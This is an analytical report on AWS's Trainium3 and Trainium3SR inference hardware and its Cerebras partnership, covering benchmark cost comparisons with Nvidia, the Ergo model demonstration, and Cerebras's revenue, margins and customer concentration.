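The range makes sense only if Trainium is cheap as well as slower. AWS submitted its first results to the AgentX test on November 25, 2026, and SemiAnalysis, which runs the test, published an analysis two days later. The comparison used GLM-5.2/5.3, an open model with 744 billion parameters, with each weight stored in 4 bits. SemiAnalysis counted the tokens each system processed per dollar of ownership cost at several output speeds. It measured speed at the 90th percentile, meaning nine in ten users received their tokens at least that fast.

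SemiAnalysis estimates that a large cloud company pays about $1.05 per chip-hour for Trainium3 and $2.31 for Nvidia's GB300. Multiplying the published results per dollar by these hourly costs gives each chip's results per hour.

| Output speed (tokens per second per user) | Trainium3's output per dollar, with GB300 as 1 | Trainium3's output per chip, with GB300 as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| about 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
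| about 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| about 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| about 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

Trainium and Nvidia's chips are nearly equal chip for chip. Trainium's advantage comes almost entirely from its price, because Amazon designs it and pays no markup to Nvidia. In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) also give the design some credit, because Trainium3 can use its full memory bandwidth even when it moves data in small pieces.

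These figures warrant caution because SemiAnalysis labels them a preview that may change, and because Bshara and other Amazon engineers helped validate some of the underlying measurements. The dollar figures estimate what the hardware costs its owner, so AWS can keep the savings as profit instead of passing them on to customers. Trainium3's lead may also be short-lived. According to Faisal, Nvidia's own results on the same dashboard show its newest system, Vera Rubin, producing 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3. If that holds up, AWS's case for Trainium as the low-cost option will depend on how many Rubin systems AWS can get and on its own next chip.

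Trainium3's weakest result was its time to first token. At peak performance, one user in ten waited at least 4.5 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds on the GB300, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026). Much of that wait is spent on prefill or in the queue for it, and prefill is the stage Trainium3 handles in the Cerebras pairing.

For short answers, a slow start can cancel most of the benefit of fast decode. If the first token takes 4.5 seconds, Trainium3 alone, at 350 tokens per second, would finish the median answer of 444 tokens in about 5.8 seconds. A wafer generating 2,000 tokens per second would take 4.7 seconds, a saving of less than a fifth. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, the total would fall from 33 seconds to 9.5. These are rough estimates, because in the test Trainium3 handled both prefill and decode for many users. Chips assigned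 only to prefill should produce the first token sooner, if AWS installs enough of them.

Nobody outside Amazon had these results in March, so the results cannot show what AWS knew when it chose Cerebras. But they support Bshara's claim that a service on Trainium alone is worth keeping. Chen and colleagues found Trainium cheaper than every other chip they had tested except Vera Rubin, at every speed they measured.

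### Was the deal aimed against Nvidia?

IEEE ComSoc described the deal as adding to the competitive pressure on Nvidia, the dominant supplier of inference chips, and Burke called it a departure from inference centered on GPUs. Both descriptions are fair, since the joint system uses no Nvidia GPU to produce an answer. But AWS's purchases are inconsistent with the stronger claim that it meant to push Nvidia out of its data centers.

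At Nvidia's conference the following week, AWS announced that it would add more than a million Nvidia GPUs to its data centers, starting in 2026. Buck said deliveries would run through 2027. The order also included Nvidia's networking equipment, although AWS has spent years developing its own. In August Amazon announced another 2 million GPUs for 2027 and 2028, and said demand had exceeded the expectations behind the March order. It also planned data centers for the US government with 100,000 GPUs. In his keynote on December 1, Garman said AWS had built "the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

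Even Trainium is coming to depend on Nvidia technology. AWS plans to build NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's high-speed connection between chips, into future Trainium generations. Under the August agreement, Annapurna will also work with Nvidia's custom version of HBM. Both would make it easier to put Trainium and GPUs in the same rack, and would let Nvidia benefit from the success of a competing chip.

AWS appears to be reducing its dependence on Nvidia rather than replacing it. A company can depend less on a supplier even while buying more from it, as long as it could get the same work done elsewhere. Software is one reason AWS keeps buying Nvidia's GPUs. Chen and Patel liked working with Trainium3 but judged its tools far less mature than CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. A customer with years of CUDA code will want GPUs even if Trainium costs half as much per hour, and AWS would lose that customer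 if it didn't offer them.

For other work, AWS has a large incentive to move to its own chips. If a Trainium3 does about as much as a GB300, as in the November test, AWS saves about $1.26 for each chip-hour it moves. That comes to $1.1 billion for 100,000 chips running all year. A credible alternative also helps AWS negotiate prices and delivery dates with Nvidia for the GPUs it still buys.

Cerebras adds little to those savings, since it is also an outside supplier and its machines are expensive. It did make AWS somewhat less dependent on Nvidia by giving it a second source of chips for fast decode. With only Groq chips, AWS would have relied on Nvidia for its fastest service as well as for most of its GPUs. But Cerebras is no longer separate from Nvidia's business, because the two companies now sell a combined system of their own. Peddie reports that customers have begun to install it and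 that the companies have planned joint products through 2027.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on the company's third-quarter earnings call that it would start selling Trainium3 to outside buyers in 2027 (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*). Until then, customers can only rent Trainium through AWS. Once Amazon sells the chips outright, it will compete more directly with Nvidia for buyers who run their own data centers.

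## The view that Cerebras filled a gap until Amazon had its own fast chip

On December 1, 2026, at its re:Invent conference, AWS presented a system in which Trainium3 processes the prompt and a chip with fast built-in memory generates the answer. AWS had announced the same division of labor with Cerebras in March, but this time Amazon had designed both chips. One interpretation of the launch, less flattering to Cerebras, is that AWS leased Cerebras machines so it could sell fast inference before its own chip was ready, and will need them less as it builds more of its own.

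The overlap between the two products is the best support for this view. In March AWS planned to run open models and its own Nova family on Cerebras hardware. In a conference speech in December, Peter DeSantis, the Amazon executive in charge of AI models and custom chips, promised to adapt more models to the new system, "whether those built by Amazon or by our partners" (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). If Amazon keeps that promise, the new system will do everything AWS said it wanted from Cerebras.

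### How Trainium3SR handles a request

Trainium3SR is a combination of machines and not a faster version of Trainium3. LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) describes it as the existing chip joined to new ones that carry a large amount of SRAM. (Some reports also use the name for the SRAM chip alone.)

Suppose a coding agent sends a request. Trainium3 handles the prefill, which means it processes the prompt and builds the KV cache. It then passes the job to the SRAM chip over EFA, the network that AWS also chose for its joint system with Cerebras. The SRAM chip generates the answer token by token. If the answer is a command, such as one to run a program's tests, one of AWS's Graviton5 general-purpose processors runs it. Trainium3 then processes the result as new input, and the cycle repeats. AWS presented this division of labor at the conference, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座*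 (2026), a Chinese report from Las Vegas. Trainium4, the next chip in the family, will also be able to do the prefill.

*AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) reports that one software kit covers both chips and that AWS said owning the whole system lets it optimize inference in new ways. With Cerebras, AWS has to connect its own software to another company's at the point where the cache moves from one system to the other.

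Still, the prefill half of the two systems is nearly the same. The work AWS did to send a cache from Trainium to a Cerebras wafer probably also helps it send one to its own SRAM chip, and vice versa. This makes it easier for AWS to swap decode hardware and so to replace any supplier of it.

### How many chips a large model needs

Amazon published little about the SRAM chip itself. In their December 4 report on the conference, Xie and colleagues listed Trainium3SR among the products for which they had details that Amazon had not yet disclosed. Ergo, the model Amazon used to demonstrate the system, implies some limits. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, so its weights take up 550 GB at four bits each and 1,100 GB at eight. The table gives the minimum number of chips needed to hold the weights, with no room left for the KV cache.

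| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips to hold Ergo at 4 bits | Chips to hold Ergo at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium3 | 144 GB of HBM | 4 | 8 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB of SRAM | 13 | 25 |
| Nvidia's Groq chip | 0.5 GB of SRAM | 1,100 | 2,200 |

Amazon's SRAM chip is probably closer to Groq's chip than to Cerebras's wafer. The machines that print chips can expose only about 860 square millimeters at a time, while the WSE-3 covers 46,225. A chip of that maximum size, with SRAM as dense as the wafer's, would hold about 0.8 GB, so Ergo would need nearly 700 of them at four bits per parameter. Amazon could lower that number by stacking or joining several pieces of silicon in one package, but one fast copy of Ergo may well still occupy hundreds of chips. That would help explain why AWS could offer only limited capacity at first.

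According to LeMagIT's headline, the new memory is 58 times as fast. If the baseline is the HBM of one Trainium3, at 4.9 TB/s, then one SRAM chip reads about 284 TB/s. A Cerebras wafer reads about 74 times as much as that chip, but it has 54 times the area of the largest ordinary chip. The two designs would then have roughly similar bandwidth per unit of silicon area.

We can use the same assumption to check the speed. Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 55 billion parameters per token, or 27.5 GB at four bits per parameter. Even if only one SRAM chip could read at a time, reading 27.5 GB would take about 97 microseconds. At Amazon's peak speed of 2,200 tokens per second, each token takes 455 microseconds, so reading the weights would take up about a fifth of the time. The rest would go to arithmetic and to passing results between chips, just as waiting for data takes up most of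 the time on a Cerebras wafer.

### The Ergo demonstration

Amazon released Ergo with open weights on launch day, so anyone who accepts the license can download and run the model. It is meant for software engineering and multi-step agents. It accepts up to a million tokens of text and can write up to 128,000 in one answer.

The standard version of Ergo on Bedrock runs on Trainium3 and exceeds 400 tokens per second. It costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. The "Turbo" version adds the SRAM chips and reaches up to 2,200 tokens per second, about five and a half times as fast. According to Millward, Amazon will announce the price of Turbo later. Dotson says that models of similar capacity generally run at less than half of Ergo's standard speed.

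Those figures come from Amazon, and Dotson and Millward report few of the test conditions. Both name the model and the hardware, but neither gives the length of the prompts, the number of SRAM chips, or how many people were using the system at once. Dotson calls the higher number a peak, while "more than 400" reads like the ordinary speed of a commercial service, so it is odd to compare them. Trainium3 might also go faster if AWS gave a whole rack to one user.

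With a model like Ergo, the hardware has to read far more of the weights at each step when it serves many users at once. Each expert layer has 256 experts, of which a token uses eight, plus a shared expert that every token uses. A single user therefore needs only a small part of the weights at each step, but different users' tokens need different experts. If the model chose its experts evenly, 22 simultaneous users would need about half of the 256 at each step, and the hardware would have to read roughly 275 GB instead of the 27.5 GB needed for one user.

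At 2,200 steps per second, one user needs about 60 TB/s of memory bandwidth, which 13 Trainium3 chips could supply in principle. Twenty-two users need about 600 TB/s, the full bandwidth of 124 chips, or most of an UltraServer. These figures leave out the time chips spend waiting for each other, which would make 2,200 steps per second unreachable in practice. Speculative decoding would lower the bandwidth requirement, but the calculation explains why Amazon built another chip for this job when its racks already had a large combined bandwidth. It also shows that the peak speed for one user is a poor guide to the cost of serving many.

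A faster decode chip shortens only the time a model spends writing. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo averages 14.3 minutes per task on AI SWE, a set of software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, compared with 21.7 minutes for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open model. If Ergo spent half of its time writing at the standard speed, the Turbo peak speed would cut the average task to about eight and a half minutes, making it less than twice as fast.

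### Why 2,200 is not a win over Cerebras

Cerebras has reported 2,100 tokens per second for Llama 70B and up to 2,000 for OpenAI's small coding model, Spark. Amazon's slightly higher figure of 2,200 doesn't show that its chip is faster, because the models differ too much in ways that affect speed.

Ergo has almost 16 times as many parameters as Llama 70B, and all of them must be in fast memory, which makes it harder to serve. Two other differences make it easier. Ergo reads 55 billion parameters per token, compared with Llama's 70 billion. Also, three of every four of its attention layers relate each token only to a recent stretch of the text before it, so the KV cache for those layers stops growing once the text is longer than that stretch. For a very long document, Ergo may need little more than a quarter of the cache it would need if every layer covered the whole text.

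Amazon also designed Ergo and Trainium3SR together, according to 智东西. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as reporting that Amazon optimized Ergo for its own chips. Xie and colleagues call Ergo's design very conservative except for one choice that they found in no other leading open model. Between the two main multiplications in each expert, Ergo sets negative numbers to zero and squares the rest. Most open models use a more elaborate formula that requires an extra set of weights, so Ergo has less to store and read. Hardware can also skip work wherever the result is zero.

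In an earlier study of the wafer, SemiAnalysis estimated that Cerebras would deliver fewer than 1,000 tokens per second on models with more than a trillion parameters. That is less than half of Ergo's peak on a model in the same size class, the most troubling comparison for Cerebras. But SemiAnalysis assumed very long prompts, which slow down decode, and its estimate predates the CS-4.

A fair test would run one model on both systems, with the same prompts, number format and number of users. Ergo would work because its weights are public, though Cerebras would need at least 13 wafers to hold it. At the conference AWS also showed tests on several models in which Trainium3SR was the fastest system, with speeds in the thousands of tokens per second, according to 智东西. The new hardware is therefore probably fast on other models too, although AWS ran these tests itself.

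### Had Amazon started before March?

Trainium3SR launched less than nine months after the Cerebras announcement. Amazon might have started work on the chip only after seeing what Cerebras could do, if it could design and build one in that time. Otherwise, it was already working on a replacement for the decode half when it announced the partnership.

Before a factory can start making a chip, engineers have to settle on an architecture, write the detailed design, check it for errors and lay out the circuits. Production then takes around three months for an advanced chip, often more. The finished chips still have to be packaged, tested and installed in servers, and engineers have to get a model running on them. To have chips ready for customers on December 1, Amazon must have sent the final design to the factory by about midsummer. If Amazon had started after the March deal, it would have had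 roughly four months for all the design work.

Designing a large AI chip takes longer than four months. Google's engineers took 15 months to design, build and deploy their first, the original TPU, and the industry still cites that project as unusually quick. Counting back 15 months from Trainium3SR's launch in December 2026 gives September 2025. Amazon announced Trainium4 in December 2025, with performance targets already set, and expects the first systems in the second half of 2027, at least 19 months later. Counting back by that interval instead gives May 2025 or earlier.

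Amazon could have saved time by reusing circuits from Trainium3 or licensing parts of the design. Xie and colleagues described the system to SemiAnalysis's paying subscribers in early October, so the project was far enough along by then for outsiders to know about it. These dates are hard to reconcile with a project that began after March 13. Amazon's chip was almost certainly in development when AWS announced the Cerebras deal, and close to production or already in it when the companies signed the full commercial agreement on June 19.

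This establishes what Amazon knew, but its intentions are harder to infer. A company that expects its own chip in December might lease a rival's machines to have something to sell in the meantime, as the gap view holds. It might also want insurance, because new chips often arrive late or fall short of their targets, or it might want two suppliers permanently. AWS would have signed much the same contract in each case: a lease for a first batch, an option to buy more, and no duty to use only Cerebras.

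Amazon's warrant gives it five years to reach the spending thresholds, which is slight evidence against the view that Cerebras was purely a stopgap. A buyer planning to leave after a few months would have little use for that much time. But a long window costs Amazon nothing, and most buyers would accept one if the seller offered it.

The Cerebras machines may also have arrived too late to fill the gap. The joint system almost certainly missed its first target date, and AWS was still an early-access partner two weeks before its own system went into limited preview. If AWS meant the joint system as a stopgap, most of the gap had passed before the system was ready, though the simpler service that runs on Cerebras hardware alone may have started sooner.

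### What the new system cannot yet replace

Trainium3SR is far from replacing anything on a large scale. DeSantis said AWS would add capacity in the new year, and Dotson reports that more will come over the next few months. A business building a product on fast inference needs assured capacity and a known price, and in December AWS could promise neither for Turbo. Cerebras machines that AWS has already leased would be useful during that shortage. AWS pays for them whether or not it uses them, and the lease runs for several years.

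Customers also choose a model before they choose a speed, so a company that has built its product on Claude is unlikely to switch just because Ergo writes faster. DeSantis conceded that Ergo is "not quite as good as the latest-generation closed-weight models". In Amazon's results on AI SWE, Ergo scored 65.4, compared with 85.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 80.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The gap was wider on Amazon's tests of very long tasks, where Ergo scored 20.5 and Opus scored 60.1. But on DeepSWE, a public coding test, Ergo scored 74.2, about three points above both Opus and Astra.

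This argument helps Cerebras less than it seems to, because AWS did not promise Claude on the Cerebras machines either. The two systems will therefore compete on Bedrock over open models and Amazon's own. Cerebras could offer some variety here, since AWS could serve a fast Kimi K3.1 Pro on wafers while its engineers are still adapting other models to the SRAM chip. In Amazon's table, Kimi beats Ergo on most of the public coding tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it scores 63.3 against Ergo's 46.2. Some customers would not want Kimi, though. DeSantis said that customers had asked for a competitive open model from an American provider because of concerns about security, regulation and continuity of supply.

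Demand for open models is growing. Millward reports that their share of the tokens passing through one gateway run by Databricks, a data-software company, rose from 7.3 percent in July to 30.9 percent in November. If that growth is typical, AWS may have enough demand for fast inference to keep both kinds of hardware in use for some time.

Defenders of the partnership can also point out that AWS has long sold rival chips next to its own. It still rents out Intel and AMD processors eight years after it introduced Graviton. At the conference where AWS introduced Trainium3SR, Garman also announced new servers with Nvidia's latest GPUs and, as Haranas reports, said customers prefer to run their GPUs close to the data they already keep on AWS. Amazon's own chips have not replaced the others, even though Chen and colleagues found Trainium3 cheaper per token than Nvidia's GB300.

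But AWS keeps Nvidia and Intel chips because customers ask for them by name and have software that already runs on them. Neither reason applies to Cerebras on Bedrock, where AWS decides which hardware runs the model. If AWS moved an open model from Cerebras wafers to its own SRAM chips at the same speed and price, the customer might not notice. Bedrock therefore gives Cerebras access to a very large number of buyers without making them loyal to it.

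The companies' public statements so far don't settle whether Cerebras was only filling a gap. The remarks by DeSantis that Millward quotes are about capacity and models, and don't mention Cerebras. Cerebras announced its partnership with Nvidia on the day of the launch. Each company was promoting a fast system that does not need the other, but neither move ends the March agreement. AWS's next order would be better evidence than either launch. If AWS buys Cerebras systems after Trainium3SR is widely available, they are more than a stopgap.

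### Trainium4 and a chip business outside AWS

Amazon's next chip should make the ordinary, cheaper service faster too. When AWS announced Trainium4 in December 2025, it aimed for six times the computing performance of Trainium3 and four times the memory bandwidth. It has since raised those targets to ten times and five times. According to 智东西, one reason for the increase is that AI agents ran hundreds of experiments on the chip's circuits, discarded the faulty designs, and made one important circuit 30 percent more energy efficient. This took less than a week instead of the months engineers had previously needed.

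In the table, AWS's multiples for Trainium4 are applied to the specifications of Trainium3.

| | Trainium3 | Trainium4 (target) |
|---|---|---|
| HBM per chip | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 4.9 TB/s | 24.5 TB/s |
| Chips in the largest tightly linked group | 144 | 1,152 |
| Combined bandwidth of that group | 706 TB/s | about 28,000 TB/s |
| Ceiling for one user, 70 billion parameters at one byte, one chip | 70 tokens per second | 350 tokens per second |

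A full group of chips would have more combined bandwidth than a Cerebras wafer's 21,000 TB/s, but delays between the chips would still make the group much slower than a wafer for a single user.

Trainium4 will also store numbers more compactly. With four bits, a chip can represent only 16 values for each weight, and AWS found that spacing them evenly wastes some on sizes that rarely occur. Its new method encodes up to 256 weights together and decodes them in hardware. AWS says the method preserves 98 percent of the precision that four bits could carry, up from 78 percent with even spacing. Customers could get better answers, or drop to three bits at about the same quality. In the example above, three-bit weights would raise Trainium4's ceiling from 350 to about 930 tokens per second.

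Trainium4 threatens Cerebras more in the middle of the market than at the top. Some customers who now need special hardware to get several hundred tokens per second may be able to get that speed from an ordinary Trainium4 server. Those who want thousands will still need something like a wafer-scale chip or Amazon's SRAM chip. Trainium4 could also improve the joint system with Cerebras, since prefill depends mainly on arithmetic, where Amazon is aiming for the largest gain. AWS does not expect the first Trainium4 servers before the second half of 2027, so Cerebras has at least seven months to establish itself at AWS.

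By then Amazon may also be competing with Cerebras outside the cloud. In December 2025, it moved Annapurna Labs into a separate organization under DeSantis, who reports to Andy Jassy rather than to Garman, the head of AWS. Annapurna now has its own profit-and-loss account. Xie and colleagues say this change led to the plan to start selling Trainium3 to outside buyers in 2027. They think Amazon has a strong case for selling the chips because it could undercut the large markups that established chip sellers charge.

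Amazon's in-house chips, which include Graviton and Nitro as well as Trainium, have passed $25 billion in annualized revenue, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026). But The Information's *Amazon Chases Google’s TPU Momentum With a Fast Inference Chip* describes AWS as a laggard in AI chips and the new system as an attempt to catch up.

The reorganization could help or hurt the partnership. Garman's AWS can now treat Annapurna as one supplier among several and keep Cerebras as another, if only to have an alternative. But DeSantis runs both the chip group and the team that built Ergo, so he can have Amazon's future models, possibly including new versions of Nova, designed for Amazon's decode chip from the start.

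How directly Amazon will compete with Cerebras depends on which chips it sells. The plan that Jassy confirmed covers Trainium3, which is slower than a wafer and appeals to buyers who want cheap tokens. If Amazon also sold the SRAM chip, a company running its own data center could buy a complete fast system for prefill and decode from Amazon instead of Cerebras. Selling only Trainium3 could help Cerebras, whose customers already use AMD and Nvidia chips to process their prompts. A cheap Trainium3 could do that job next to a wafer in data centers outside AWS.

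## What the deal does for Cerebras's sales and its dependence on a few customers

Two buyers in Abu Dhabi, the AI company G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, provided about 86 percent of Cerebras's $510 million in revenue in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO*. In December 2025 OpenAI placed an order worth about forty times Cerebras's revenue for that year. Selling through Bedrock could give Cerebras a large number of ordinary customers for the first time, but it could also make the company dependent on AWS as well.

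### The case for selling through Bedrock

A bank that wants to buy fast inference directly from Cerebras has to approve a new supplier, check its security and negotiate a contract, which can take months. If the bank already uses Bedrock, it has done most of this work for AWS. Many large companies have also promised to spend a minimum amount with AWS over several years in return for a discount. Spending on a fast model in Bedrock would normally count toward that minimum, so a team could try Cerebras's hardware without asking for a new budget.

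In its results for the first quarter of 2026, Cerebras presented the AWS partnership as global distribution for "every startup, AI native, and enterprise company". Cerebras would need years to build that kind of reach itself. It spent $14.7 million on sales and marketing that quarter, about a fifth of what it spent on research and development.

AWS's choice may also persuade buyers who never use Bedrock. AWS designs its own AI chips and buys Nvidia's by the million, so its engineers can judge an unusual machine better than most customers can. Their approval would be especially useful to Cerebras, which has already been hurt by relying on one foreign buyer. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, provided about 83 percent of Cerebras's revenue in 2023. According to Asplund's *Cerebras vs Nvidia*, the company postponed its first attempt at a stock-market listing after regulators raised questions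 about its Emirati revenue.

### The case that AWS is one more powerful buyer

The opposing view is that the deal gives Cerebras one buyer, AWS, however many companies use its machines. Cerebras leases or sells the machines to AWS, and companies that buy tokens through Bedrock are AWS's customers. AWS sets the price, bills them and can see how demand is changing. Cerebras's Andrew Feldman told analysts in August that "fast inference is priced at a premium", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems' stock plunges, despite posting solid earnings and guidance* (2026). On Bedrock, AWS sets that premium and keeps whatever is left after paying for the hardware.

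AWS can also move the work to its own Trainium3SR, perhaps without customers noticing. If it does, Cerebras will have helped AWS find out which customers want speed and how much they will pay, and AWS will serve them without Cerebras.

Cerebras keeps some protection because it still sells from its own cloud. A software company that discovers fast inference on Bedrock can compare prices and buy directly from Cerebras, which limits how much AWS can charge. This works best for start-ups. The bank in the first example came to Bedrock to avoid adding a new supplier, so it is unlikely to leave for a somewhat lower price.

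### Revenue, margins and backlog

Cerebras reports revenue under US accounting rules (GAAP) and also publishes core revenue, which leaves out data center costs that it passes on to customers at almost no profit and adds back the value of warrants it has given to large customers. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the machines and running the service. Backlog is revenue that customers have committed to but Cerebras has not yet earned.

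24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) gives the third-quarter split between hardware and cloud services. 第一财经's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026), a short item from a Chinese financial news service, gives a gross margin of 20 percent without saying whether it is the GAAP or core figure. It is almost certainly the GAAP figure. Cerebras had forecast a core gross margin of 38 to 40 percent, and its core operating loss was smaller than it expected, which would be hard to explain if its core gross margin had been half the forecast.

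| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAP revenue | $193.4 million | $180.1 million | $210.8 million |
| Hardware | $110.6 million | $54.1 million | $68.9 million |
| Cloud and other services | $82.8 million | $126.0 million | $141.9 million |
| Core revenue | $191.3 million | $209.9 million | $230.9 million |
| GAAP gross margin | 45% | 14% | 20% |
| Core gross margin | 47% | 41% | 38–40% (forecast) |
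| Core operating margin | −2% | −16% | −14% |
| Backlog at end of quarter | $25.0 billion | $25.4 billion | $26 billion |

Cerebras took in more revenue in nine months than in all of 2025. The growth came from its cloud business, which grew from 43 percent of revenue in the first quarter to 67 percent in the third. Third-quarter hardware sales fell 29 percent from a year earlier.

Warrants given to big customers account for most of the gap between Cerebras's GAAP and core gross margins. In the second quarter, Cerebras (2026) deducted $44 million from revenue for these warrants, about three quarters of the difference in gross profit. The company leaves them out of its core figures because they cost no cash. But shareholders bear the cost, since Cerebras gives up part of the company to win the orders. With the warrants counted and its other adjustments kept, the gross margin for the quarter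 was about 25 percent, compared with the 41 percent it reported as core.

In hardware, the warrant deduction came to 34 percent of core sales. Most of that was probably for G42, which received new warrants during the quarter and has mainly bought machines. At the end of June, Cerebras had another $1.13 billion of customer warrants to deduct from future revenue. That is modest compared with a backlog of $25.4 billion, but a few large buyers were able to demand these warrants. Small companies buying tokens on Bedrock could not ask for shares, though Amazon, which would be selling to them, already has a warrant.

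### From Abu Dhabi to OpenAI

G42 provided 87 percent of Cerebras's revenue and 97 percent of its hardware revenue in the first half of 2024, according to Sacra's *Cerebras Revenue Concentrated in G42*. In 2025, MBZUAI provided 62 percent of revenue and G42 provided 24 percent, according to 7wData.

In its quarterly filing for early 2026, Cerebras calls its two largest customers only A and B, and states that they are related to each other. The figures indicate that Customer A is MBZUAI, so Customer B must be G42. Customer A accounted for 78 percent of the money customers owed Cerebras at the end of 2025, and 7wData puts MBZUAI's share at 77.9 percent. Customer A's share of revenue also nearly equals the share that Cerebras billed to Europe, the Middle East and Africa, both in early 2026 and a year before.

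| Period | Total revenue | G42 | MBZUAI | OpenAI | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $99.5 million | 64% | 24% | — | 12% |
| All of 2025 | $510 million | 24% | 62% | — | 14% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $193.4 million | 11% | 63% | 9% | 17% |

The Abu Dhabi buyers' combined share of Cerebras's sales fell from 88 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 74 percent in the first quarter of 2026, but their purchases grew from about $88 million to $143 million. Sales to everyone except them and OpenAI nearly tripled, from roughly $12 million to $33 million. That growth is encouraging for Cerebras, but little or none of it came from Bedrock, because AWS announced the deal less than three weeks before the quarter ended.

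OpenAI's share of sales was still small in early 2026, at $16.9 million, but its contract will increase it. OpenAI has committed to each part of its 750 megawatts of capacity for three or four years and can extend to five. It also has an option on another 1,250 megawatts by the end of 2030. In January it lent Cerebras $1.0 billion at 6 percent interest to help build the capacity.

The loan offers a way to track how fast OpenAI's use is growing, because Cerebras can repay it in computing services instead of cash. In the first quarter, Cerebras credited $21.6 million of OpenAI's bills against the balance. In the second, the balance fell by $65 million, to $918 million, and Cerebras's cash flow statement lists no cash repayment. OpenAI's credited bills therefore tripled from one quarter to the next, to about a third of Cerebras's second-quarter revenue. OpenAI's actual share of revenue may have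 been somewhat different, because a company can bill a customer before it has earned the money. Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call*, a summary of the August call with analysts, also attributes the growth in cloud revenue to OpenAI.

By the end of June, Cerebras had classed $736 million of its loan from OpenAI as due within a year. If it repays that amount in services, OpenAI alone will receive more from Cerebras by mid-2027 than all of Cerebras's customers bought in 2025. Cerebras is therefore replacing its dependence on a few earlier customers with dependence on OpenAI, and the AWS deal has little to do with that change.

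The new concentration is safer in some ways, because OpenAI has signed for a stated quantity over several years, whereas the Abu Dhabi buyers' hardware orders can fall sharply from one quarter to the next. But if the contract ended for a reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras might have to repay the rest of the loan at once.

In March, Cerebras expected to earn about 16 percent of its $25.0 billion backlog, or $4 billion, over the next two years, and 45 percent in the two years after that. OpenAI accounts for a large part of the backlog. In November the company forecast core revenue of $940 million to $960 million for 2026 and three times as much for 2027, according to 证券时报's *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. Those forecasts imply about $3.6 billion of revenue from April 2026 to the end of 2027. Most of that could come from the backlog Cerebras already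 had in March, before AWS signed its full contract. Cerebras can therefore come close to tripling its revenue without any sales through Bedrock, provided it delivers to OpenAI on time.

### What AWS has added so far

AWS was not among the three customers that each made up at least 10% of Cerebras's first-quarter revenue. All other customers together spent about $33 million, so AWS cannot have paid more than that and probably paid far less.

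The backlog gives a rough idea of what AWS committed to when it signed its commercial agreement in June. It rose by $0.4 billion in the second quarter, while Cerebras earned $0.18 billion in revenue. If all of that revenue came out of the backlog, customers added about $0.6 billion of new commitments. Other customers also signed agreements that quarter, including the AI coding companies Cognition and Lovable. On this estimate, AWS's firm commitments are at most 2 percent of the backlog.

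But the estimate could be too low. US accounting rules treat leases separately from other contracts, so the backlog may exclude AWS's initial lease. It also excludes any machines that AWS may buy later but has not committed to buy. The figures are consistent with a small first batch and a large option for more, which is how Cerebras described the agreement to investors.

After the third-quarter results, Wheatley argued that the slow growth in backlog did little to settle concerns that the deals with AWS, Oracle and Microsoft were all small. That is a fair reading for AWS, with the reservation about leases, but not for Microsoft. Feldman said on November 12 that the companies had signed about a month earlier, which puts the agreement in mid-October, after the quarter had closed, so the $26 billion backlog cannot include it.

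Sales through Bedrock will also start later than Cerebras had hoped. In August the company said it expected to bring the split system to Bedrock in the first quarter of 2027, at least seven months after the date Amazon gave in March. Until then, the joint system cannot bring Cerebras any new users, and AWS's payments depend on the lease and any advance orders.

To account for a tenth of Cerebras's 2027 revenue of about $2.85 billion, AWS would have to spend $285 million. At SemiAnalysis's rough price of $1 million per system, it would have to buy about 285 machines that year, or lease considerably more. An order that size would noticeably change the customer mix, but OpenAI would still be a far larger customer. Any risk of AWS controlling Cerebras is therefore for 2028 or later, and depends on Bedrock succeeding. If Bedrock sells little, Cerebras loses a promising sales channel but is hardly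 more dependent on AWS than it was in March.

### Other routes since March

Cerebras also has a partnership with AMD, which announced in July that its Helios racks would handle prefill for Cerebras wafers (AMD, 2026). The combined system was running in Cerebras's own cloud by November, so this partnership reached production before the AWS one, although it began four months after the AWS announcement. This is probably partly because Cerebras controls that cloud and did not have to fit its machines into another company's service.

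| Partner | Announced | Where customers use the service | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | March | Bedrock | Split system expected in early 2027 |
| AMD | July | Cerebras's cloud | In production |
| Gimlet Labs | October | Gimlet's own deployments | Early access |
| Oracle | By November | Oracle's cloud services | Due in 2027 |
| Microsoft | November | Not disclosed | First revenue expected in early 2027 |
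| Nvidia | December | Cerebras's cloud and customers' data centers | First customer installations under way |

Nvidia and Cerebras have done the most to let other companies install the combination. Their reference design, a tested plan for connecting the machines, puts both companies' hardware in one cluster, and Nvidia's Dynamo software coordinates the two stages. An operator can move GPUs between processing prompts for the wafers and other work as demand changes. A company that already runs Nvidia racks could then add Cerebras machines without replacing them or going through AWS. The partners planned to offer the same combination in Cerebras's cloud before the end of the year.

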